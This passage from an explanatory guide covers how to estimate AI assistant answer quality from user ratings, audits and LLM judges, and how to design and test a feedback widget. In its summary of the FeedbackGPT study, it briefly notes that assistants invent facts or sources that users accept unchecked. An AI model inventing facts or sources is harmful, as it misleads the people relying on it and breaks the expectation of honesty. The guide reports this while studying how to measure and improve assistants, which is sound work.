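The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It equals the share of bad answers that users report minus the share of good answers that they report, here 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. J is 1 when users report every bad answer and no good ones. If J is 0, they are as likely to report a good answer as a bad one, so the reports can't be used to estimate how many answers are bad.

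Dividing by J magnifies random error as well as correcting the bias. If the analyst knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly, the standard error of the corrected rate is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / J

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* the number of replies. To keep the standard error the same when J falls, *n* has to grow in proportion to 1/J². The table shows how many replies the company would need for a margin of 2 percentage points, with the observed rate held at 12%.

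| J | Sample needed, relative to perfect ratings | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1,600 |
| 0.55 | 3.3 | 3,400 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 11,000 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 100,000 |

A rating is therefore too ambiguous for a given purpose if the company can't collect the number of replies that the rating's J requires. A company with 5,000 replies a month that wants a margin of 2 points needs a J of at least √(1,000/5,000), or about 0.45. If a margin of 5 points is acceptable, a J of 0.18 would be enough.

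J also measures the effect of wording. In the social media experiment by Globig and colleagues, "distrust" had a J of about 0.16 as a sign that a post was false, and "dislike" about 0.03. Estimating the share of false posts would take about 40 times as many ratings with "distrust" as with a perfect button, and about a thousand times as many with "dislike".

A button's J depends on which quality it is used to measure. Users might press thumbs-down on 50% of rude answers and 5% of polite ones, but on 12% of inaccurate answers and 8% of accurate ones. The button would then be a reasonable measure of rudeness (J = 0.45) but a very poor measure of accuracy (J = 0.04).

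### Where the error rates come from

The analyst doesn't know users' sensitivity and specificity and has to estimate them from an audit, which adds uncertainty. Suppose 2,000 users replied, and reviewers checked a random 200 of the AI answers they had rated. The reviewers found 25 bad answers and 175 good ones. Users had reported 15 of the bad answers and 9 of the good ones. The estimated sensitivity is 60%, but with only 25 bad answers its margin of error is 19 percentage points.

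Lee and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. In the notation used here, with *b* for the true rate, *s* and *t* for sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of bad and good answers that reviewers checked, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *b*²*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *b*)²*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀] / J²

For the help site, this correction gives a margin of error of about 7.3 percentage points. But reviewers audited 200 random answers and found 25 bad, which alone gives an estimate of 12.5% with a margin of 4.6 points. The corrected estimate is less precise than the audit alone because the correction used the audit only to measure users' mistakes and left out its direct evidence of how many answers were bad.

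The correction is therefore worthwhile mainly when a company can measure the error rates once and reuse them. Reusing them is risky because the rates can change, as the earlier example of the button "Not what I expected" shows. In March, customers pressed it for 20 of 50 incorrect answers and 130 of 450 correct ones, so J was 0.40 − 0.29 = 0.11. In April, they pressed it for 130 of 320 incorrect answers and 20 of 180 correct ones, so J was 0.41 − 0.11 = 0.30. The button received 30% of the clicks in both months. An analyst who applied March's error rates to April's clicks would therefore conclude that 10% of April's answers were incorrect, the same as in March, but the actual figure for April was 64%.

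*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar result with real data. Two AI models answered biology questions with known correct answers, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. An LLM judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers but 0.38 on Qwen's. The judge's uncorrected grades put Gemma 13 points behind. Correcting both models' results with a single set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points, so the correction increased the error while the result still looked statistically convincing. Fiedler advises measuring J separately for each model, reporting it with an interval, and making weaker claims if it is low or differs between models.

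The formula also fails when there are no reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, describes a batch in which an LLM judge reported no failures. If specificity is 100%, the corrected rate is zero divided by the sensitivity, so it is zero even if the judge misses most failures. The study also warns against measuring sensitivity in one unit and the observed rate in another. Users might notice 60% of the conversations that contain a bad answer but only 20% of the individual bad answers, so a sensitivity measured per conversation can't correct a rate counted per message.

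### Why averaging stars can mislead

The older widget on the help site collected stars for two versions of the assistant.

| Version | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 60% | 4.22 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 8% | 37% | 55% | 4.47 |

B has the higher average rating, but A's users may have been more satisfied on average. Satisfaction can be modeled as a continuous quantity, with people giving five stars when it is above 4.5, four stars when it is between 3.5 and 4.5, and so on. Under this model, you would expect these ratings if satisfaction averaged 5.0 with A and 4.6 with B but varied much more with A (a standard deviation of 2, compared with 0.8). Because ratings stop at five stars, the average reflects A's bad experiences in full but not how much some users loved it.

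An average counts each extra star the same, but going from four stars to five might take a much larger improvement than going from three to four. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, argue for models that treat ratings as ordered categories instead of numbers. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019), in a tutorial on these models, warn that averaging can show differences that don't exist, miss real ones or reverse their direction.

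Researchers still commonly assume that the gaps between ordered ratings are meaningful. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, reviewed 94 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Of 527 statistical tests on ordered ratings, 319 made this assumption. Some of the 319 were tests that researchers often choose in order to avoid it, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

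An ordinal regression estimates where the boundaries between ratings lie. The basic equation, with a term for each person's habits, is:

P(rating ≤ *k*) = *F*(*c*ₖ − *q* − *u*)

Here *c*ₖ is the boundary between rating *k* and the next one up, *q* is the quality of the answer, and *u* is the person's generosity. *F* turns the result into a probability, usually with a normal or logistic curve. Subtracting *u* shifts all of a person's boundaries by the same amount, so a strict person needs a better answer to give five stars.

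Suppose *F* is logistic and the boundary for five stars is 0. A strict person (*u* = −1) has a 38% chance of giving five stars to an answer with a quality of 0.5, and a generous person (*u* = 1) has an 82% chance. If quality rises to 1.5, those chances become 62% and 92%. The generous person's chance rises much less because it was already high.

People can also differ in how much of the scale they use. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby, in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, describe survey respondents who keep to the middle and others who use only the upper or lower end. Their model gives each person a stretch, *s*, as well as a shift:

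P(rating ≤ *k*) = *F*((*c*ₖ − *q* − *u*)/*s*)

A feedback log rarely contains enough ratings per person to estimate these habits. The documentation for *rscaleUsage*, a program that fits this model, advises against using it when each person has answered only a few questions. If someone has left only one rating, and it is five stars, no model can separate the person's generosity from the quality of the answer. *Two is better than one* (2026) explains, for thumbs-style ratings, that personal differences average out if a platform matches people to items at random. Matching on a help site isn't random, because experienced users ask harder questions. These users may also be stricter, so the differences may not average out.

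These models also assume that every rating reflects one underlying quality, which is untrue if some people give three stars to mean "I can't tell". A related method can reveal such problems. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments, to measure how hateful the comments were. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model, which compares each option with the one below it:

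log[P(*k*)/P(*k* − 1)] = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

*θ* is how hateful the comment is, *δ* is how hard it is for a comment to score highly on the question, *α* is the rater's strictness, and *τ*ₖ is the extra hurdle for option *k*. The hurdles should rise from one option to the next. If they don't, at least one option is never the most likely choice, however hateful the comment. This happened with the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, even though the language models agreed well with one another about violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Raters can therefore agree well on a question even when one of its options is never the most likely choice.

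The usual remedy is to merge options. The hate speech question about genocide had already been reduced from five options to two for human raters. An analyst with old star ratings could similarly merge two and three stars if people seem to use them interchangeably. The model can't recover why someone gave three stars, but merging avoids treating a meaningless difference as a real one.

Researchers also use ordinal models to compare graders of AI answers. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) compares ratings of AI and human answers using a model with a separate term for each participant. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for whether the grader was a person or a language model. A single analysis can then estimate which AI system gave better answers and how much stricter the language model grader was.

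For many decisions, an average is good enough. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) say in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* that averages are sufficient for putting items in order, though they distort the distances between them. The order is least reliable when one set of ratings is much more spread out than the other, as with versions A and B. Even then, the ordinal model may not answer the company's question. If the company mainly wants to avoid failures, it should choose B, because 11% of A's ratings are one or two stars and almost none of B's are.

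### Estimating raters' accuracy without knowing the right answers

When several people or language models rate the same answer, an analyst can estimate each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, without knowing which answers are good. Dawid and Skene proposed a method for this in 1979. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), they wanted to infer patients' true responses from recorded answers that might contain mistakes.

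The model assumes that each answer is either good or bad and that each rater has a fixed sensitivity and specificity. If a share *b* of answers are bad, the probability of a set of ratings is:

P(ratings) = *b* × Π P(rating *j* | bad) + (1 − *b*) × Π P(rating *j* | good)

The symbol Π means multiplying the probabilities for all the raters. Software starts with a guess about which answers are bad, perhaps from a majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's accuracy. It then uses those accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change.

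The result can overrule a majority. Suppose that 20% of answers are bad, one reviewer is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The accurate reviewer calls an answer bad and the others call it good. The two products are:

- Bad: 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0304
- Good: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.0144

The chance that the answer is bad is 0.0304 / (0.0304 + 0.0144) = 68%, although two of the three reviewers approved of it.

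The method normally needs at least three raters for each answer, because with fewer there are more unknowns than independent numbers in the data. The unknowns are the true share of bad answers and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. One rater provides one number, the share of answers rated bad, for three unknowns. Two raters can produce four combinations of ratings, whose shares add up to 100%, so they provide three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three raters can produce eight combinations, which provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of these methods, adds that the three must rate enough of the same items and that their ratings must carry some information.

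Most chatbot answers have only one reader, so analysts usually can't use a method that needs several ratings of the same answer. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, 2017) offers a partial solution for labelled images. It trains a model to predict the labels from the images, then gives less weight to labels from people who often disagree with the model's predictions. But this requires a model that can judge the items reasonably well, and enough labels from each person to measure their disagreement, which two thumbs-downs in a year would not provide.

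Dawid and Skene's method is more useful for audits, where a company can have three reviewers or three LLM judges rate the same answers. The main danger is that the judges' mistakes may not be independent. Suppose 100 answers are wrong, and all three judges catch the 60 with obvious errors and miss the 40 with subtle ones. The judges agree on every answer, so the software estimates 60 wrong answers and a sensitivity of 100% for each judge, when the real sensitivity is 60%. Adding more judges with the same weakness would only make the estimate look more certain.

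Treating answers as simply good or bad can also cause errors. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes another way to combine LLM judges, shows that if quality is continuous, the scores from Dawid and Skene's method retain some error however many answers the judges rate. A long answer with one minor slip falls between good and bad, and raters may disagree about it because they draw the line in different places, not because they are careless.

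### Combining many cheap labels with a few trusted ones

The audit of 200 answers on the help site gave a more precise estimate than the correction based on J, but it didn't use the replies about the other 1,800 answers. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both:

estimate = *R* + *λ*(*U*ₒ − *U*ₐ)

*R* is the share of audited answers that reviewers found bad. *U*ₐ is the share of audited answers that users reported, and *U*ₒ is the share of unaudited answers that users reported. *λ* (lambda) determines how much weight the users' reports get.

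Reviewers found that 12.5% of the 200 audited answers were bad, and users had reported 12% of the 200. If users also reported 12% of the other 1,800 answers, the audit sample looks typical and the estimate stays at 12.5%. If they reported 14%, the sample probably contained slightly too few bad answers. With *λ* at 0.51, the best value for these data, the estimate rises to 12.5% + 0.51 × 2% = 13.5%.

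The margin of error falls from 4.6 percentage points for the audit alone to 3.9. The gain is modest, but the company already had the replies. The correction based on J, which used the same data, had a much larger margin of 7.3 points.

Users' mistakes don't bias the result, because they affect both *U*ₒ and *U*ₐ and cancel out on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that this holds for any fixed *λ*, even when the cheap labels (here, the user ratings) are biased. If the ratings are useless, the best *λ* is close to zero and the estimate is almost the same as the audit result, but the correction based on J would have a very large margin of error.

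The gain depends on the correlation, *ρ*, between the cheap labels and the reviewers' judgements. If there are many cheap labels, *n* reviews are worth about:

*n* / (1 − *ρ*²)

If an LLM judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.7 with the reviewers', 200 reviews combined with those verdicts would estimate the error rate about as precisely as 390 reviews alone. Ordinary thumbs-downs would help far less because they are so rare. Suppose that 12% of answers are bad, and that users give a thumbs-down to 5% of bad answers and 0.5% of good ones. The correlation between a thumbs-down and a bad answer is then about 0.14, so 200 reviews combined with thumbs-downs would be only as precise as about 204 reviews alone. The thumbs-downs would still be useful for finding errors.

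The method assumes that the audited answers are a random sample of the answers the company wants to know about. It fails if reviewers pick the answers that look suspicious, or if they audit answers from March and apply the result to May. Lee and colleagues show that the correction based on J still works when the mix of good and bad answers changes, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Prediction-powered inference is therefore safer if the company can audit a fresh random sample every month. Otherwise, the company has to rely on old error rates, which may no longer apply.

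In Fiedler's biology test, a version of prediction-powered inference that used separate audited answers for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 15 percentage points instead of 4.8. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where the software chooses which models people compare next based on earlier votes, which most versions don't allow. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for calculating in advance how many trusted labels a study needs.

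### What no model can recover

Every method here relies on some difference in the data between good and bad answers, such as how often users report them or what reviewers see when they read them. No method can distinguish between two reasons for a click if both leave identical records.

Suppose 300 customers press "OK" on the help site. Some mean that the answer was adequate, and others just want to close the box. Let *w* be the share who mean "adequate". The probability of any particular record is:

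P(record) = *w* × P(record | adequate) + (1 − *w*) × P(record | closing the box)

If the two groups ask similar questions, receive similar answers and behave the same way afterwards, the two probabilities on the right are equal. Then *w* cancels out, and the data fit a share of 10% just as well as one of 90%.

A statistical model may still produce an estimate when the ratings can't show what customers meant. If the analyst starts by assuming that about half of the customers meant "adequate", a Bayesian model will report about half, with an interval that makes the estimate look like a finding. The analyst can check for this by rerunning the model with a different starting assumption, such as 80%. If the estimate moves to 80%, it came from the assumption.

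Keeping the conversations helps only with differences that are visible in them. Reviewers can read the 300 answers and count how many were correct, which may be all the company needs. But they can't tell which customers had read the answer before pressing "OK". The company could start asking customers today, but it would learn only what people mean by the button now. To apply the result to last year's clicks, it would have to assume that people meant the same thing then, which it can't check from the old log.

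## How should a new feedback widget be designed and tested?

The software company needs a new widget because no analysis can recover what customers meant when they pressed "OK" on the help site. It will get more usable data if it designs the buttons last, after specifying, in order, the decision the ratings will inform, the quality they should measure, and the analysis.

### Start with the decision

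Suppose the company wants to decide each week which help pages to rewrite. It originally wanted to know how often the assistant was correct, but customers often can't judge that when they read an answer. So the company has reviewers check correctness and asks customers whether the answer dealt with their question, which they are more likely to know. It then ranks the help pages by how often customers report a problem with answers based on them.

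This settles several points before anyone designs the interface. The software has to record which help page the assistant used. A five-star scale would add little, because the analysis only depends on whether the answer worked. Customers also need a way to say that they haven't tried the answer yet.

The company should also check that someone has time to act on the results. Wikipedia once had a tool that let readers comment on articles. The Signpost (2013), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, asked Oliver Keyes, who worked on the tool, whether there were enough people to deal with all the feedback. Keyes replied "probably not", and said editors rated between 30% and 60% of the comments as useful. Someone has to read every comment to find the useful ones, which would take about 33 hours a week for a company that receives 1,000 comments a week and spends two minutes on each.

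### The new buttons

The company replaces "How was this answer?" with "Did this answer your question?" and offers four buttons.

| Button | Intended meaning | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | The answer dealt with the question | Counts it, and has reviewers check a random few |
| "Partly" | Some of it helped, but something was missing or didn't work | Offers a list of reasons, and has a writer check the help page |
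| "No" | The answer did not deal with the question | Offers the reasons and a link to support staff, and has a reviewer read the conversation |
| "Can't tell yet" | The customer hasn't tried the answer | Shows the answer again two days later and repeats the question |

The first three buttons now form a single scale, and the fourth gives people with no opinion an option outside it. A customer who learns that the deadline for a refund has passed can truthfully press "Yes". The box also has a separate cross for closing it, so nobody needs to press a rating button to dismiss it.

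The dashboard showed the same counts with the old buttons in March, when 450 of 500 answers were correct, and in April, when only 180 were. Suppose that with the new buttons, customers who get a correct answer press "Yes" 70% of the time and each of the other three buttons 10% of the time. Those who get an incorrect answer press "Yes" 20% of the time, "Partly" 10%, "No" 40% and "Can't tell yet" 30%.

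| Button | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 325 | 190 |
| "Partly" | 50 | 50 |
| "No" | 65 | 146 |
| "Can't tell yet" | 60 | 114 |

The company would now notice that something had gone wrong. It still couldn't tell from the dashboard what share of answers were correct, because 64 of the 190 customers who pressed "Yes" in April had received an incorrect answer. It also couldn't learn anything from the buttons about customers who didn't press one.

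A "Yes" is still somewhat ambiguous, since a customer might press it because the assistant replied to the question, even though the steps failed. "Did this solve your problem?" would be clearer for instructions but odd for a question about refund policy. Both wordings encourage people to agree. The second request also misses some of the worst failures if it appears only on the site, since a customer whose password reset didn't work may be unable to log in and see it.

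### What Frik and colleagues recommend

Frik and colleagues wrote guidelines based on their eBay research, and eBay plans to adopt some of them. Most of the guidelines have drawbacks as well as benefits.

| Recommendation | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Put the thumbs directly below the answer | All participants noticed them there | People who don't scroll to the end won't see them |
| Use a label such as "Share feedback", not "Helpful" | People may report a wider range of problems | The ratings concern different qualities |
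| Make reasons and comments optional | People who won't explain can still vote | Fewer votes come with an explanation |
| Offer six to eight reasons, let people choose several, and put "Other" last | The list covers most complaints | People have more to read |
| Add a separate "Report a problem" link | People with serious complaints may look for one | Complaints end up in two places |
| Accept one rating per answer, with a few seconds to withdraw it | People know whether they have voted | They can't change the rating after trying the answer |

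The second recommendation conflicts with the new help-site question. "Did this answer your question?" asks about one quality, which makes the ratings easier to interpret but may discourage someone from reporting that an answer was offensive. "Share feedback" may encourage such reports but makes the ratings harder to interpret. Because the help site needs a measurement, it keeps the narrow question and adds a "Report a problem" link for everything else. The help site also departs from the last recommendation, because customers who press "Can't tell yet" must be able to rate the answer later.

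Extra steps can bias the ratings as well as reduce their number. Frik and colleagues warn that people who think they have to give details may leave without submitting their vote. Suppose 80 customers press thumbs-up and 20 press thumbs-down, but only a thumbs-down opens a form, and half of those who see it leave. If the software records a thumbs-down only when the customer submits the form, the company gets 80 positive and 10 negative ratings, and approval appears to be 89% instead of 80%.

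Saving the first click as soon as it is made avoids this, but the company then receives the rating before the customer has seen any privacy notice inside the form. A short notice beside the buttons would help. Frik and colleagues also suggest a heading such as "Would you like to tell us more?", which shows that the rest is optional.

One recommendation is to move popular reasons to the top of the list and perhaps remove rare ones, but to keep those about bias and harm however rarely people choose them. Reordering the list could distort comparisons between months. People may choose a reason partly because it comes first, in which case moving it up would make it look more common. It is safer to keep the order fixed, or to randomise it for each customer and leave "Other" at the end.

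Opinions differ on whether satisfied and dissatisfied users should see the same follow-up. Frik and colleagues recommend separate lists, since the things people praise differ from the things they complain about. The Wikimedia Phabricator post that criticised Wikipedia's form proposed asking everyone how to improve the article, whether or not they had found what they wanted, arguing that this would make replies easier to interpret and alternative designs easier to test. The help site can offer different reasons after "Yes" and "No" but ask the same question above the comment box.

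### Reasons that someone can act on

A list of reasons is most useful if each one points to something the company can fix. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment at Meta that supports this. Paid crowdworkers talked to chatbots that searched the internet before replying. After each reply, the workers said whether it was satisfactory. If it wasn't, they described the problem and said whether the chatbot needed a better search query, should have used the search results better, or had some other fault. They then supplied a better query, picked out the relevant passage or wrote a better reply.

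The researchers trained two chatbots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, on different kinds of feedback. New conversations with crowdworkers produced these shares of good replies:

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Satisfactory or not (best method) | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies written by users | 40.3% | 52.2% |
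| Corrections to the search query or choice of passage | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Those corrections plus satisfactory or not | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Knowing which step had failed helped the chatbots more than any other single kind of feedback, and adding a plain good-or-bad rating helped further. The ranking partly reflects the training methods, which had to differ for comments and ratings. The chatbots were far weaker than current ones, and the workers were paid to give feedback on every reply. Xu and colleagues warn that asking the public for so much detail might put people off.

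The help site can apply the same idea with much less effort from customers. After "Partly" or "No", it offers these reasons, each of which goes to someone in particular:

- "It answered a different question" goes to the team that runs the search system.
- "The steps didn't work" and "Something was missing" go to the writer of the help page.
- "Hard to follow" goes to whoever maintains the assistant's instructions.
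- "I understand the answer but disagree with the policy" goes to the billing department.
- "Offensive or biased" and "Inappropriate or harmful", two labels that Frik and colleagues propose, go to a reviewer the same day.
- "Something else" opens the comment box.

### Helping people explain what is wrong

Even a good list doesn't show a writer which sentence to change. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why people give AI assistants so little specific feedback. Feedback here means messages that tell the assistant how to improve its work, such as "shorten the second paragraph". It doesn't include ratings.

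In half-hour interviews, 10 of 16 people complained that the assistant lost track of the conversation. Eleven of the 16 often used AI for complex tasks such as coding and research, and the other five, including schoolteachers and retired people, did not. When the assistant went wrong, people often repeated the request, started a new chat or finished the work themselves. The less experienced users often gave up because they didn't know they could give feedback.

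From the 11 experienced users' accounts, the researchers identified four barriers, each of which involves a failure by the assistant and a reaction by the user:

- **Common ground**: the assistant drifts away from the goal, and the user abandons the conversation.
- **Verifiability**: the assistant invents facts or sources, and the user accepts its work without checking.
- **Communication**: the assistant doesn't ask what an unclear request means, and the user can't put the problem into words.
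- **Informativeness**: the assistant does too much or too little, and the user just writes "try again".

Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot based on GPT-4o with extra tools for giving feedback. The paper's introduction mentions six, but the description of the system covers seven:

| Tool | What it lets the user do | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Comments and highlights | Mark a passage and comment on it | Common ground |
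| Undo and redo | Return to an earlier point in the conversation | Common ground |
| Feedback huddle | Answer the model's questions to make a vague complaint specific | Communication, informativeness |
| Quick actions | Send a common instruction with one click | Informativeness |
| Feedback evaluation | Get advice on a message before sending it | Communication, informativeness |
| Explanation | Ask how the model interpreted the feedback | Verifiability |
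| Split view | Compare two versions of an answer | Verifiability |

Twenty people each wrote one text with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, in random order, spending at least 20 minutes on each. They chose from three topics, such as a plan to improve their neighbourhood. The researchers then classified every message in which someone tried to correct or guide the assistant.

| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
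|---|---|---|
| Messages that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Messages that said what to change | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Clearly expressed messages | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length of a message (characters) | 242 | 585 |
| Satisfaction with the text (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Perceived productivity (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |

The differences in the first, second and fourth rows were statistically significant. The difference in clarity was not, and people still sent instructions such as "Need one more version". Some of the extra length may be the highlighted passages, which FeedbackGPT added to users' messages. Sharma and colleagues also describe the feedback as more frequent, but they report the length of messages, not the number sent.

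More specific feedback did not make people noticeably happier with the result, and no independent reviewers judged whether the texts were better. Nine of the 20 participants still felt the burden of giving the right feedback was on them. The participants were volunteers recruited mainly through technology companies and universities, and each used FeedbackGPT for only one writing task. The study tested all seven tools together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

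Comments and highlights are probably the easiest features to adopt. Participants said in interviews that marking a passage saved them from copying it and explaining where the problem was. On the help site, a customer who presses "Partly" could tap the step that failed. But Sharma and colleagues' participants got a revised draft in return for their feedback. A customer who has already given up on an answer has less reason to help, so the company should make the tap optional and, if possible, offer a corrected answer immediately.

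### Four tests before launch

The company first tests the widget in interviews, where it shows customers real answers, asks them to press a button and explain why, and compares each explanation with the button's intended meaning. It should also ask why they didn't choose the neighbouring button. If one customer in ten misreads "Partly", 22 interviews give a 90% chance of finding at least one such customer (1 − 0.9²²). After changing a label, the company needs new participants, because the old ones already know what the label is supposed to mean.

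Next, the company can ask people to rate the same answers again a week or two later. If 40 people press "Partly" the first time, and only 16 press it again while 20 switch to "Yes", the boundary between the two buttons is unclear, and the company should reword them or combine them in the analysis. People must not try the instructions between the two ratings, because someone who changes from "Can't tell yet" to "No" after a failed attempt is using the widget as intended. If people remember their first choice, the ratings will look more consistent than they are.

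The third test randomly assigns each customer to one of two wordings, so that nobody sees both. The wording that attracts fewer clicks can be better, because the value of each rating is proportional to J². Suppose that out of a million answers, wording A receives 6,000 ratings with a J of 0.3, and wording B receives 4,000 with a J of 0.5. A's ratings are worth about 540 perfect ones (6,000 × 0.3²) and B's about 1,000 (4,000 × 0.5²), so B is nearly twice as informative with a third fewer clicks.

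Wikipedia's developers ran a test of this kind on search results. They asked readers of an article whether it suited a particular search, using four wordings of the question, and readers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". Wikimedia Phabricator's *Search Relevance* gives early counts from 371 to 405 displays of each wording. Asked "Would you click on this page when searching for…?", 15 readers said yes and 60 said no. Asked "If someone searched for…, would they want to read this article?", 42 said yes and 65 said no. Yeses made up 20% of the yes and no answers with the first wording and 39% with the second. The gap is nearly three standard errors, but these were the two wordings of the four whose results differed most.

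The counts alone can't show which wording is better. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, later compared the replies with relevance scores from people who had graded search results. Replies to the question about "someone" predicted those scores more accurately than replies to the three questions addressed to "you". Predictions were very accurate once at least 40 readers had responded for a given search and article, and were best with 70 or more. A help site shouldn't simply copy the wording, because its customers rate answers to their own questions, while these readers judged searches that the developers had chosen. That may also be why "unsure" was more common than "yes" with all four wordings.

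The fourth test compares ratings with an audit, in which reviewers judge a random sample of rated answers without seeing the ratings. The company then calculates J for each wording. If customers press "No" for 40 of 100 bad answers and 10 of 100 good ones, J is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, with a margin of error of about 0.11. Finding 100 bad answers takes about 1,000 reviews if a tenth of the rated answers are bad. The company can save work by reviewing a larger share of the answers rated "No", but it must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

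Before running any of these tests, the company should write down what result would make it reject a wording. Otherwise it may be tempted to keep the version that gives the assistant the highest score.

It also helps to test one change at a time. According to The Signpost's *Technology report* (2012), the developers of Wikipedia's article feedback tool spent three weeks finding out which design produced the most useful feedback, then tested where to put it on the page. If they had changed both at once for everyone, they could not have told which change had affected the feedback.

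### How many ratings does a comparison need?

Once the widget works, the company will want to use it to compare versions of the assistant. Suppose 75% of ratings are currently thumbs-up and the company wants to detect a rise to 78%. It accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of ratings needed for each version is:

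*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.75 and *p*₂ is 0.78, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for 5% significance and 80% power. The result is about 3,130 ratings. The programmers in *Reading Between the Lines* rated 0.6% of turns, and at that rate each version would need about 520,000 turns. Smaller differences require far more:

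| Rise from 75% to | Ratings per version | Turns per version at a 0.6% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 76% | 29,000 | 4.8 million |
| 78% | 3,130 | 520,000 |
| 80% | 1,090 | 180,000 |
| 85% | 250 | 41,000 |

These figures assume that every rating comes from a different person. If each person leaves two ratings, with a correlation of 0.3 between them, detecting a rise to 78% takes about 4,070 ratings per version, collected over 680,000 turns. With ten ratings per person, it takes about 11,600 ratings per version, collected over 1.9 million turns.

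A small company can't wait for that many turns. It could ask randomly chosen customers for a rating. If 20% replied, it would need about 15,700 requests per version to get 3,130 ratings. Or it could use ratings to detect only large changes, and have reviewers check for smaller ones.

A company can't reduce the traffic its test needs by comparing this month's ratings of the new version with last month's ratings of the old one. In the Claude data behind *Who's in Charge?*, 75.7% of ratings were thumbs-up in October 2024 and 73.4% in November, with 42,857 ratings in each month. If the ratings are independent, that 2.3-point drop is nearly eight standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. Whatever its cause, a monthly change of that size could hide most of a real 3-point improvement, so the company has to run both versions at the same time.

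### Changing the wording later

When the company later improves the widget, new ratings may no longer be comparable with earlier ones. If Wikipedia's developers had switched overnight from the "you would click" question to the "someone" question, the share of yes answers would have nearly doubled even though the search results stayed the same.

The software should give every version of the widget a number and store that number whenever the widget appears or a customer submits a rating. A log should record what changed in each version, including the question, the labels, the order of the reasons and the position on the page, and when each group of customers first saw that version. Each translation needs its own number too, since "Partly" may sound more critical in one language than in another.

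A log records when a change happened but not how much it affected the ratings. To measure the effect, the company has to show the old wording to one random group of customers and the new wording to another during the same weeks. Suppose 75% of ratings are positive with the old wording and 68% with the new one. The assistant is the same for both groups, so the 7-point gap comes from the wording. If 71% of ratings are positive with the new wording three months later, the company can report a 3-point improvement from 68% instead of a 4-point fall from 75%.

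With 3,130 ratings for each wording, the margin of error on the 7-point gap is about 2 points. The gap may change if customers start asking different kinds of questions. The company can check by leaving 5% of customers on the old wording, but this will reveal only large changes. At a response rate of 0.6%, a site that gives a million answers a month would receive about 300 ratings from that group, enough to estimate the group's share of positive ratings to within about 5 percentage points.
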